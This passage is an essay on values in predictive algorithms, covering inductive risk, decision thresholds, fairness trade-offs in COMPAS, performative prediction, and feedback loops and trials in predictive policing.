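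Van de Poel's account must be extended to apply to AI systems. A traditional system, such as an airport, consists of artifacts, people and the rules that people follow. An AI system also contains artificial agents, which act without step-by-step instructions and change their behaviour in response to what happens, and coded rules that govern those agents. The same two conditions can apply to the whole system. It embodies a value if people designed at least some of its parts for that value, and if those parts lead the system to promote that value when everyone follows the rules.

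Suppose the probation service in the earlier example has an AI agent plan 300 visits a month. Its developers want the eastern and western halves of the city to receive equal attention, so they start it at 150 visits each. They also let it adjust the plan to find more people whom the police later arrest. Because the police patrol the east more heavily, the agent gradually moves to 200 visits in the east and 100 in the west. The system embodied equality between districts in its first month but no longer does, although nobody decided to abandon that value.

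Unlike a dike, a learning system can learn to protect one village at the expense of another, so its developers have to keep checking which values it still embodies and redesign it when necessary. They could also make the equal split a rule that the agent can't change. This might work better than trying to give the agent a concern for fairness, because the rule would hold whatever the agent learned.

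The original violence score is a harder case, because nobody intended it to rate the east as more dangerous than the equally violent west. On van de Poel's account, the program fails to embody fairness but doesn't embody unfairness, since nobody designed it to be unfair. The company still has a duty to correct the pattern once it knows about it.

Heyndels goes further, arguing that harmful functions can make a technology value-laden even if nobody intended them. One example is an HP camera that followed a white woman's face but not a Black man's. Miller uses the same example and admits that it doesn't meet his principle, which gives only a sufficient condition. He still thinks such failures can reveal what a company assumed about its customers.

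Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, who write about the ethics of computing, take the opposite view, that only people have values. On their account, the values in this case belong to the police, the company and the probation service, and the program contains only numbers.

These positions differ on where the value lies, but all of them are consistent with the same facts about the program. If the service replaced every officer with someone who had no prejudice against the east, the scores would stay the same. So even if Johnson and Verdicchio are right, the score is not neutral in the way Greer's customers would want, because the user's good intentions are not enough to make its results fair.

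### Who gets the excuse

Pitt suspects that people who deny that tools are neutral want to escape responsibility for what they do. They can say the machine made them do it, an excuse he calls absurd. If a driver's brakes fail and the car hits a child, Pitt blames the driver for neglecting the brakes, or whoever made, installed or inspected them for doing a bad job, rather than the brakes themselves.

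Miller answers that the excuse works in both directions. Arms companies defend themselves by saying that they only supply neutral tools. Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, told the Nuremberg court that he had dealt only with technical matters. In his memoirs he wrote that he had exploited the devotion of technicians, who had no scruples about their work because it seemed morally neutral to them. According to an essay published by the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, the neutrality thesis seems to absolve inventors and support a general policy of open innovation.

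Neither excuse follows from the theory people use to support it. Pitt thinks that brakes contain no values, but he still blames the person who made them badly. Heyndels thinks that artifacts can embody values, but traces those values to people's intentions or blameworthy ignorance. Miller is right that technology can make people do things, as when a bridge too low for buses forces their passengers to go somewhere other than the beach. But those passengers have no choice, whereas a gun makes killing easier for someone who could still put it down. The gun's design may give its manufacturer some responsibility without reducing the shooter's.

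## The value judgements inside a prediction

A risk score that only estimates how likely someone is to be arrested can seem like a neutral measurement, with the moral questions left to the probation service when it decides what to do. Philosophers of science were already arguing in the 1950s about whether scientists could leave moral questions to other people in this way, and much of the current debate about machine learning repeats their arguments.

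### How sure is sure enough

Richard Rudner, the philosopher whose view of decisions Pitt borrowed, argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists make value judgements in their role as scientists. The usual arguments that science involves values were that scientists choose which problems to study and that they have prejudices. Rudner thought these arguments were weak, because a critic can reply that the choice comes before the science starts and that prejudice is a failure to do science properly.

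Rudner started from only two premises, that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job and that no evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has decided the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone checking that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison should demand more evidence than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever consciously asked themselves that question.

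Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, which is the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. As Heather Douglas (2000) explains in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, a scientist who relaxes the standard of proof for a given test gets more false positives and fewer false negatives, and only a better test can reduce both. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas contrasts an emergency room, which treats many healthy people as possible heart attack patients so that it misses very few real ones, with a criminal court, which lets some guilty people go so that it convicts fewer innocent ones.

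### From harms to a threshold

A little algebra turns this trade-off into a threshold. Let p be the probability that a person is dangerous. Let C(false alarm) be the harm of acting against someone who is not dangerous, and C(miss) the harm of failing to act against someone who is, each measured by how much worse it is than the right decision would have been. If the service acts, the expected harm is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). If it doesn't, the expected harm is p × C(miss). Acting is better when

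(1 − p) × C(false alarm) < p × C(miss).

Moving everything that contains p to one side gives

p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss)).

Elkan (2001) derives this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms. Suppose the service sends a counsellor, and its managers think a miss is nine times worse than a false alarm. The threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1, so they should send a counsellor to anyone whose risk is above 10%. Now suppose the action is locking someone up, and they think a false alarm is four times worse than a miss. The threshold is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, so they should not lock up even a person with a 75% risk.

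The harms can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example, a bank that refuses an honest card payment loses its 2% fee and annoys the customer, which costs it another $20. If it approves a fraudulent payment, it loses the whole amount and forgoes the $20 benefit of stopping the criminal. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 4%, but a $50 payment only if the chance is above about 23%.

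The rule also works backwards, from a threshold to the values behind it. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* describes a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. That doctor's threshold is 10%, so a missed cancer counts as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* explains that a patient who wants a biopsy only at a risk of 20% or more thinks a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The doctor and the patient can therefore agree about the risk and still disagree about whether to do the biopsy.

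Many programs use a threshold of 0.5 by default. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) explains that this threshold gives the fewest errors if the scores are the best possible estimates. But counting errors treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which can lead to strange results when the predicted event is rare. In the earlier example, the police later arrested 300 of the 10,000 people on probation. The table gives the total harm under three policies, counting each false alarm as 1.

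| Policy | False alarms | Misses | Harm if a miss counts as 1 | Harm if a miss counts as 4 | Harm if a miss counts as 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 300 | 300 | 1,200 | 2,700 |
| Flag scores above 20 | 210 | 210 | 420 | 1,050 | 2,100 |
| Flag scores above 10 | 810 | 110 | 920 | 1,250 | 1,800 |

The data are the same in every column, but the best of the three policies depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If the two errors count equally, the best policy is to flag nobody, which is right about 97% of the people on probation. If a miss is four times worse, the threshold of 20 is best, and if it is nine times worse, the threshold of 10 is best.

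### Jeffrey's reply

Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that scientists must make value judgements if they accept hypotheses. He concluded that they should only assign probabilities to hypotheses, not accept them, and that other people can decide what to do with those probabilities.

His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate a child needs to be surer that it is safe than a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will therefore give at least one of them the wrong advice in some cases. Using the strictest standard for everyone doesn't help, because it is too strict for the vet. If the scientist instead gives both of them the probability p, each can apply the threshold rule using their own assessment of the harms.

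Jeffrey admitted that this view had serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence gives a hypothesis a probability, and it doesn't look much like ordinary science. Electrodynamics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probabilities.

### Answers to Jeffrey

Rudner had expected this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 70% has still accepted a hypothesis, that the probability is 70%, and that accepting it also requires a judgement about how bad a mistake would be. Douglas endorses the argument and writes that, to her knowledge, Rudner's critics have not addressed it. But Jeffrey did, on the last page of his paper. He answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses of any kind, including those about probabilities, though he conceded that the objection was weighty and might be fatal to his view.

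Jeffrey seems right about belief, since a person can be fairly confident that it will rain without first accepting a claim about how confident they are. Several recent philosophers take his side. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that Douglas and others have failed to refute him, and Hatchwell renews the defence in *Individual values and inductive risk*. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, argues that an idealised scientist who reasons by the rules of probability need not make value judgements about anything except knowledge.

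Douglas has a better argument than the regress, based on how real scientists arrive at their probabilities. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave rats dioxin for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups looked at the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Counting doubtful slides as healthy makes dioxin look safer and may weaken regulation, while counting them as cancerous may lead to needless regulation. In the 1990s, an industry-sponsored re-evaluation led to weaker water-quality standards in Maine.

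A defender of Jeffrey could ask the pathologists to give each slide a probability and carry the uncertainty through to the final result. Douglas replies that scientists often can't estimate that uncertainty. Many studies rely on death certificates, for example, which are particularly unreliable for some rare cancers, and nobody knows exactly how unreliable. Even with better estimates, if experts disagree about what should count as a tumour, somebody has to settle the definition before the pathologists can assign a probability to a slide.

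Scientists who advise governments also face the problem that policy makers often act on their advice without working through the probabilities. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele therefore defends Rudner's conclusion for advisers in particular, partly by appealing to the difference between private and public decisions.

### How far the reply protects a score

A program might fit Jeffrey's description better than a scientist does. Gabbrielle Johnson considers this defence in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, using the example of COMPAS, a program that gives US judges a score for the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe, describes a five-step process in which the score belongs to the first step, assessment, and people do the rest. Like the doctor and the vet, two judges may use the score for different decisions, one to decide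 on bail and the other to decide who gets help staying out of trouble.

Elkan advises engineers to divide the work in the same way. They should train the program on the data as they are, get the best probabilities they can, and weigh the harms afterwards. The common alternative is to change the data. If a miss is nine times worse than a false alarm, engineers can discard eight ninths of the records of people the police did not arrest, train the program on the rest and leave the threshold at 50%. The decisions should be roughly the same, but a person whose real risk is 10% now gets a score of 50%. Anyone who reads that score as a probability will be badly misled, because it already includes the engineers' view of the harms.

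Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, finds this kind of choice throughout programs that sort cases into two classes. In a model for detecting cancer, developers make a miss count for much more than a false alarm during training, so the value judgement helps shape the model itself. But Karaca thinks that once the developers have chosen the test data and the measure of performance, how well the model fits those data is a matter of fact, free of social values.

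Jeffrey's reply therefore holds for a score if it is an honest estimate of a probability and goes to someone free to weigh it. Johnson doubts that many programs meet these conditions. Most go on to classify people or trigger an action, and studies have found that risk scores sway judges' rulings. Finch's Machine fails the first condition because it supplies a social security number with no probability attached, so somebody or something has already decided how much certainty is enough.

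In *Values in Machine Learning* (December 2025), Tom Sterkenburg objects to the claim that values run through every part of these programs. Data never force a single conclusion, so engineers must make further assumptions, but they often choose them simply to improve accuracy. The designers of a 1989 neural network that read handwritten digits built in the assumption that a shape stays the same when it moves slightly. They also trained the network to reduce squared error, because their training method could not work with a plain count of mistakes. Sterkenburg agrees that the evidence alone did not force the choice of squared error, and leaves open whether such practical reasons belong with ethical and social ones. It would be odd to call that choice moral, since the choices that need moral scrutiny are mostly those that change who bears the errors.

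### Target, proxy, data and population

Developers have to choose what a system predicts, even if its probabilities are perfect. The probation service could ask who is most likely to become violent, or whom a counsellor is most likely to help. These questions may produce very different lists, because some of the most dangerous people will ignore the counsellor.

Someone also has to judge whether the target is predictable at all. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest in which researchers tried to predict how the lives of children and their families would turn out, and mostly did badly. Governments may miss a chance to make policy more effective and consistent if people wrongly conclude that such outcomes are hard to predict, or spend public money on systems that don't work if people wrongly conclude that prediction is easy. The paper recommends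 expecting models to have low accuracy on average and to do consistently worse for large groups of people.

Once developers have a target, they usually need a proxy for it, and the best-known example of a bad proxy comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a program that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Its target was future health needs, and its proxy was future health costs, which are easy to find in insurance records. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care.

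The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, and it did not use race as an input. Yet at the score that automatically qualified patients for the care programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this gap would raise the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers told the manufacturer, which found the same pattern in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Together they trained a version on a mixture of health and costs, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. New York's regulators also asked UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary sold the program, to show that the program did not discriminate or to stop using it.

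Jeffrey's reply does not solve this problem, because the sicker patients would still have missed out even if the developers had reported every estimate honestly and left every decision to the hospitals. A different threshold would not have solved it either, because any given score corresponded to a different state of health in each group.

Using old data also involves choices. Any program trained on old records relies on the future resembling the past, and Ratti argues in *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction* that this assumption can itself carry values. In the probation example, it means assuming that the police will keep patrolling the east more heavily. Those patrols would also produce more arrests there, which would become training data for the next version of the program.

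It also matters whom the data describe. Johnson discusses a sleeping drug whose trials failed to account for differences between men's and women's metabolism, so many women took too high a dose. A change of population can make an accurate score inaccurate even when nothing else changes. If another city bought the violence program, and the police there arrested 1.5% of people on probation instead of 3%, someone with a score of 20 would have a real risk of only about 11%, according to a formula that Elkan derives for such cases.

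### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people with their later arrests. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, the program had labelled about 45% of the Black defendants as higher risk, but only about 23% of the white defendants. Northpointe replied that the label meant much the same thing for both groups, because roughly six in ten of the people who received it in each group were later rearrested.

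Both sides were right about the numbers, and the program could not have satisfied both of them. To see why, take a group of N people and define four quantities:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group whom the police will rearrest.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of those people whom the program fails to flag.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of everyone else whom the program wrongly flags.
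- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people whom the police will rearrest.

The program correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) people and wrongly flags N × (1 − p) × FPR. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong flags for every correct one. So

(1 − p) × FPR = p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV) / PPV,

and dividing by (1 − p) gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

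Dai and Xiao credit this equation to Alexandra Chouldechova. Suppose PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.35 in two groups of 1,000 people each, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3. In the first group, the police will rearrest 500 people. The program flags 325 of them, along with about 217 of the other 500, so the false-positive rate is about 43%. In the second group, the police will rearrest 300 people. The program flags 195 of them and 130 of the other 700, so the false-positive rate is about 19%.

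The developers could lower the first group's false positive rate to 19%, but only by giving up one of the other equalities. If FNR stays at 0.35, PPV in the first group must rise to about 0.78, so a flag would mean a 78% risk in one group and a 60% risk in the other. If PPV stays at 0.6, the program must miss about 72% of the people in the first group whom the police will rearrest, compared with 35% in the second.

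Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. According to Dai and Xiao, that result has only two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates. The same arithmetic applies to a judge who sorts defendants by instinct, so the problem is not limited to software.

### Which measure matters

Johnson sees Rudner's argument on both sides of the COMPAS dispute. Critics think wrongly labelling Black defendants as dangerous does so much harm that courts should demand more certainty before applying the label. Defenders answer that deciding without the program also has risks, because judges who rely on their own judgement may be more biased than the program.

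False-positive rates, the critics' measure, can differ between groups even when the program treats everyone with the same risk in the same way. Suppose that everyone has a risk of either 60% or 20%, and that the program identifies these risks perfectly and flags everyone whose risk is 60%. If three quarters of one group and one quarter of the other have the higher risk, the base rates are again 0.5 and 0.3. The false-positive rates are then 60% in the first group and about 14% in the second. Unequal false-positive rates are therefore a reason to investigate a program, but they don't prove that it is unfair.

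The defenders' measure has a worse problem, because it assumes that the proxy is a fair stand-in for what it represents. The violence score in the earlier example can be perfectly accurate about arrests and still rate the east of the city as twice as dangerous as the equally violent west. The health-care program would have passed a similar test on costs. Anyone who relies on PPV needs a reason to think that the recorded outcome means the same thing in both groups. There is good reason to doubt that it does for rearrest in the United States.

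This is why James Johndrow and Kristian Lum, whose 2019 method Johnson discusses, adjusted their predictions so that Black and white defendants received the same distribution of scores. They could not learn the real crime rates from police records, so they chose equality between the groups and said that policy makers and ethicists should judge the choice. Johnson doubts that the same remedy would suit men and women, because men do commit more crime overall. Equal scores also limit accuracy. Dai and Xiao report that if a program flags equal shares of two groups with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, its error rates in the two groups must add up to at least 20%.

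The conflict between the other measures is often milder in practice. Dai and Xiao cite a study of 18 real datasets by Bell and colleagues. When the researchers allowed small differences between groups, they found many models that came close to satisfying the conflicting measures. The equation also implies small differences when base rates are close. If the base rates were 0.5 and 0.48 in the example above, the false-positive rates would be about 43% and 40%, a gap that many people could accept. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, the gap remains 24 points unless another measure differs between the groups.

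Dai and Xiao argue that developers should keep the conflicting measures instead of choosing one. They say that each measure expresses what some people mean by fairness, and that training a program on several at once can stop it from exploiting the weaknesses of any single one. That is a good reason to report them all, since a city that sees only PPV would never learn about the 43% and the 19%. But the probation service still has to decide whose homes to visit, and when the measures produce different lists, someone must judge which mistakes are worse.

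## Predictions that change what they predict

Jeffrey's scientist can supply a probability and leave the decision to someone else because nothing the doctor or the vet decides changes whether the batch of vaccine contains active virus. Decisions based on predictions about people often do affect the outcome. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that charges a loan applicant a high interest rate because it expects them to default. The higher payments then make default more likely. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about.

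Suppose that 5% of a group of applicants would default at a bank's normal interest rate and 20% at its high rate. The bank charges the high rate to anyone whose predicted risk is above 10%. If its model predicts 20%, they all pay the high rate and 20% default. If its model predicts 5%, they all pay the normal rate and 5% default. Either forecast would come true, because the forecast determines the rate and the rate affects how many applicants default. The bank could ask for two probabilities, one for each rate, and then decide as Jeffrey recommends. But if it has only ever charged this group the high rate, it can't learn from its records what would happen at the normal one.

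The loan forecast is self-fulfilling because acting on it makes it more likely to come true. A forecast is self-defeating if acting on it makes it less likely to come true, as when police patrol a street where a program predicts burglaries and the burglars stay away. In "The Minority Report", Anderton decides not to kill after reading that he will. The same forecast can be either, depending on how people act on it. A high violence score might be self-defeating if the probation service sends a good counsellor, and self-fulfilling if repeated searches lead to the person losing a job.

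A prediction's accuracy is hard to interpret when the prediction affects the outcome. A forecast of a crime looks wrong afterwards if it prevented the crime, and a forecast of default looks right even if it pushed the borrower into default.

### Stable models and best models

Developers usually assume that the cases a model will meet come from a fixed source, whichever model they choose. Perdomo and colleagues drop this assumption. They write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people use that model. A model's performative risk is its average error on the data that its own use produces:

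PR(θ) = average error of model θ on cases from D(θ).

They then define two kinds of success.

- A model is *stable* if no other model would do better on the data that its use produces. Retraining it on those data gives the same model again.
- A model is *optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, when each model faces the data that its own use produces.

A simplified version of their coin example shows the difference. A coin has a 60% chance of landing heads if the forecast is 50%. Each percentage point added to the forecast above 50% raises the chance of heads by a quarter of a point. The error is the squared distance between the forecast and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0.

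| Forecast of heads | Actual chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62.5% | 0.2350 |
| 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.2322 |
| 70% | 65% | 0.2300 |

The forecast of 63.3% is stable because it matches the chance it produces. But 70% is "optimal" for the forecaster because it has the lowest error, even though it is five points too high. It makes the coin more biased, so each toss is easier to predict. A developer who cares only about accuracy can therefore have a reason to push people towards predictable behaviour, whether or not that is good for them.

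Developers often respond to changing data by retraining, which works in the coin example. A forecast of 60% leads to a 62.5% chance of heads, so the next forecast is 62.5%, which leads to a 63.1% chance. Each round closes three quarters of the remaining gap to the stable forecast.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition for this, using three quantities. Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the model changes by a given amount. The other two describe how the error depends on the model's settings, which can be pictured as the height of a bowl with the best model at the bottom. Convexity, γ, measures how strongly the bowl curves where it is flattest. Smoothness, β, limits how quickly the slope can change when the settings or the data change. A small change in the data moves the bottom only a little if the bowl curves strongly, but can move it a long way if the bowl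 is nearly flat.

Retraining two different models multiplies the distance between their settings by at most ε × β/γ. If this factor is below 1, which means that

ε < γ/β,

the distance shrinks every time, and repeated retraining settles on a single stable model wherever it starts. If sensitivity reaches that ratio, retraining can fail to settle. Imagine a traffic app whose users all avoid a road if it predicts a jam there with a probability of 50% or more, and all take the road otherwise. A forecast of 100% leaves the road clear, so the retrained forecast is 0%, which causes a jam, so the next forecast is 100% again. No forecast is stable, and retraining goes back and forth forever.

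When sensitivity is low and the error meets some further conditions, stable and optimal models are close together. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that in general they can be far apart, and therefore develops methods that look for the optimal model directly instead of retraining until the model stops changing.

According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), a model is stable if the data that its use produces can't show that another model would be better. The bank's forecasts of 20% and 5% are both stable in this sense. The theorem that allows only one stable model doesn't apply here, because the default rate jumps at the bank's threshold. A bank that started with the 20% forecast could check its records every year and never find out that the same applicants could have had a 5% default rate.

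### Two districts with the same amount of crime

A prediction can also change the records without changing the facts. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but past records happen to show 11 crimes in one and 10 in the other. Each day the police predict that their only patrol will find a crime in the district with the higher total, and they send it there. The patrol records one crime wherever it goes, so the prediction is right every day. After a year the totals are 376 and 10, and the first district has 97% of the recorded crime.

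In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues study a gentler rule, under which the district with more records gets more visits but the other still gets some. They represent the records of two districts as red and black balls in an urn, one colour for each district. Each day an officer draws a ball to decide where to go, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes in.

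When two districts have equal crime, each district's share of patrols eventually settles at a random level, whose probabilities depend only on the starting records. If the starting records are 11 for the first district and 10 for the second, the first ends up with 52% of patrols on average, but about one time in three its share is below 42% or above 63%. The police never learn that the districts have equal crime, however long they collect data.

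When the districts have different crime rates, the result is more extreme. If a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other, all the patrols eventually go to the second, but the shift can be very slow. If both districts start with 10 records and one officer makes one visit a day, a rough calculation from the average growth of the records suggests that the patrols would take about 800 years to reach even a two-to-one split. With a hundred visits a day, it would take about eight years.

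The feedback loop can run faster when the gap between districts' crime rates is larger. Ensign and colleagues simulated patrols in two districts of Oakland, California, using estimated drug use to stand in for the true crime rates. The district with the higher rate should have received 56.7% of the patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, as old records gradually dropped out, the patrols converged on that district alone.

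Residents' crime reports can weaken the loop, because people can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. When reported crimes and crimes that officers discover count equally, the paper's equation gives the busier Oakland district a long-run share of about 60%, which is slightly wrong.

To remove the remaining error, Ensign and colleagues ignore some of the crimes that patrols discover. If 90% of patrols go to one district, the police should ignore 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those in the other. Suppose the two districts have equal crime, and 100 patrols find 90 crimes in the first and 10 in the second. After the correction, nine crimes remain in each district, so the counts are equal too.

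This remedy works only if the police know how often they went to each district and keep going to both. It would not help the city that always sends its only patrol to the district with the higher total, because discounting cannot replace the data missing from the other district. It also assumes that patrols discover crime, and residents report it, in proportion to the true rate. If people in one district are afraid to call the police, the corrected records will still be wrong.

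### The case for forecasting crime

Police must choose where to patrol, and crime is concentrated in a few places. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes software that chose twenty squares, each 150 metres across, for every 12-hour shift in Maidstone, a police division in Kent, England. The squares covered 0.11% of the land but contained 9.8% of the crimes. Concentrating patrols on such places often reduces crime. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) cites a review in which noteworthy reductions were reported for 80% of police interventions at crime hot spots.

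Human judgement, the alternative to software, has its own biases. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) lists many studies of racial bias in traffic stops, searches, drug arrests and the use of force. Human judgement can also create feedback loops. An officer who keeps returning to the streets where earlier arrests took place will make more arrests there, and nobody can correct the officer's hunch by giving less weight to the information behind it.

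Mohler and colleagues also compared the software's predictions with those of professional crime analysts. They sent no officers to the Kent squares, or to the Los Angeles squares on the days used for this comparison. The software's squares contained 9.8% of crimes in Maidstone, compared with 6.8% for the analysts' squares. The figures were 6.8% and 4.0% in nearby Sevenoaks, and 4.7% and 2.1% in a Los Angeles division. This is good evidence that the software predicted reported crime better than these analysts did, though more than 90% of crimes happened outside its squares.

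### From better forecasts to less crime

Predicting a crime doesn't prevent it. Kent Police stopped using its crime-prediction software, and a superintendent said in The Week's *Can you police by machine?* that the software had a good record of predicting where crime was likely, but that it was harder to show it had reduced crime.

Mohler and colleagues tested this in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between 2011 and 2013. On each of 510 test days across the divisions, a random draw decided whether a division's officers received the software's map or an analyst's. The maps looked the same, and the officers didn't know there were two kinds. At average patrol levels, the software's maps were associated with 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, a 7.4% drop. The analysts' maps were associated with a drop about half as large, which could easily have been due to chance.

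The random draw makes this a fair comparison between software and analysts, but Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are too imprecise to show that the software reduced crime more. The 7.4% figure is weaker evidence because it comes from comparing days with more and less patrol time, which the researchers did not assign at random. Officers visited the squares when they were free, so a quiet day may have allowed more patrolling rather than resulted from it. Five of the researchers held stock in PredPol, a company that sells such forecasts, and two of them had founded it.

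In one division of the trial, 4.7% of crimes (46 of 986) occurred inside the software's squares when officers did not have its map, compared with 3.9% (38 of 981) when they did. The forecast may have defeated itself because patrols deterred crime in those squares, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

Ratcliffe and colleagues tested different ways for police to use crime forecasts. They randomly assigned 20 Philadelphia districts to four groups. One group carried on as usual, without the forecasting software. In another, officers were told at the start of each shift which areas the software had flagged. The other two groups also sent a dedicated car to those areas, marked in one group and unmarked in the other. Over three months, the marked cars coincided with 31% fewer property crimes than expected, and neither of the other two approaches produced a meaningful reduction.

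That pattern suggests that visible police deter property crime, while the forecast alone does little. But the squares were so small, and crimes in them so rare, that the estimates are very uncertain. Ratcliffe and colleagues also doubt that the reductions were large enough to affect crime across a district. The experiment didn't test whether the software chose better places than an analyst would have, because no group sent marked cars to squares chosen by an analyst.

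Other results are mixed. According to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing*, crime fell by 8% and 9% in two zones of Atlanta that tried PredPol in 2013, while it rose in the zones that didn't. The zones weren't chosen at random, so they may have differed in other ways. The research organisation RAND ran a randomized trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, and found no meaningful drop in property crime.

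### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

Brantingham and colleagues used the Los Angeles trial to test whether the software made arrests more biased. They compared the ethnicity of people arrested on days when police used the software's maps with that of people arrested on days when police used the analysts' maps. The shares of Black, Latino and white people were similar, and the small differences were well within what chance would produce (p = 0.70).

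Arrests inside the predicted squares roughly doubled, from 169 on analyst days to 326 on software days, after adjustment for the unequal numbers of days. Most of this increase reflects the higher crime in the software's squares. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third. Still, people living in those squares had about twice as many arrests nearby, even though the total for each division hardly changed.

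This study is good evidence that switching from analysts to this software didn't noticeably change who was arrested. It can't show that the arrests were fair, because the analysts' maps and the officers' behaviour could have been biased on both kinds of day. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge this and add that arrest records leave out stops and searches that end without an arrest.

The trial also does not test the loop that Ensign and colleagues describe. The software learned from burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims usually report, so arrests did not feed back into its forecasts. A program that learned from drug arrests would be much more exposed to the loop, and Brantingham and colleagues agree that pessimism may be justified in such cases.

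### The models of Avon and Somerset Police

In *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted* (June 2026), an investigation for Liberty Investigates and WIRED, Wilding and Burgess reported on a police force in south-west England that had built at least 23 predictive models. They obtained more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 of the models and gave them to Eticas, a firm that audits algorithms. Eticas concluded that most of the models had low precision, also called PPV, the measure that defenders of COMPAS relied on. A model for predicting burglars had a precision below 10% for more than three years.

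The force says that it never deployed the burglary model and that an automated process went on scoring an old file. If that is right, the false alarms may have harmed nobody, but the low score also can't be explained by police visiting the people on the list and preventing their burglaries, which would have been the most favourable explanation. When a model is in use, an audit of past scores can't distinguish a bad forecast from one that led the police to prevent the crime. Telling them apart would require a comparison group of people with similar scores whom the police left alone.

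A model with low precision may still have learned something. If one person in a thousand commits a burglary, a list on which one in ten does is a hundred times better than chance, but it is still wrong about nine in ten of the people on it.

More recent figures for the model behind the force's Offender Management App look better on this measure. Three in four of the people it flags go on to offend, but it flags only one in three of the people who later offend.

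Two other models used police records and Bristol City Council's data about schools, housing and families to score children's risk of sexual or criminal exploitation. The police force then wanted to cover a wider area, but it failed to agree data-sharing with the other councils and rebuilt the models on police data alone. Staff noticed that recent victims of sexual offences were scoring lower than people who had committed burglaries. The council stopped using the models by 2023. When independent reviewers tried to test them, nobody could find the source code or the list of variables, so nobody can now say how many children the models missed.

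The force checked for racial bias by comparing the average scores of white people and people of colour, and found no significant difference. Eticas replied that this doesn't test for discriminatory results. Two groups can have the same average score even if the program wrongly flags far more people in one of them. Avon and Somerset Police say on their website that they regularly review their models and switch them off where appropriate. But a force spokesperson told WIRED that its dedicated ethics group had never met, because no potential ethical issue had come up with any model.

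### Drivers chosen by their bank records

The Los Angeles software picked out places, but predictions about individuals can lead police directly to someone who is not suspected of any particular crime. The European Union bans some predictions of this kind. In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* revealed that US Border Patrol units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams analyse financial activity and pass the names of drivers to local police. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* reports that one unit is near the Canadian border and another near the Mexican border. An earlier Associated Press investigation, published by PBS as *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (2025), found that Border Patrol also uses licence-plate cameras and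 an algorithm to flag suspicious journeys.

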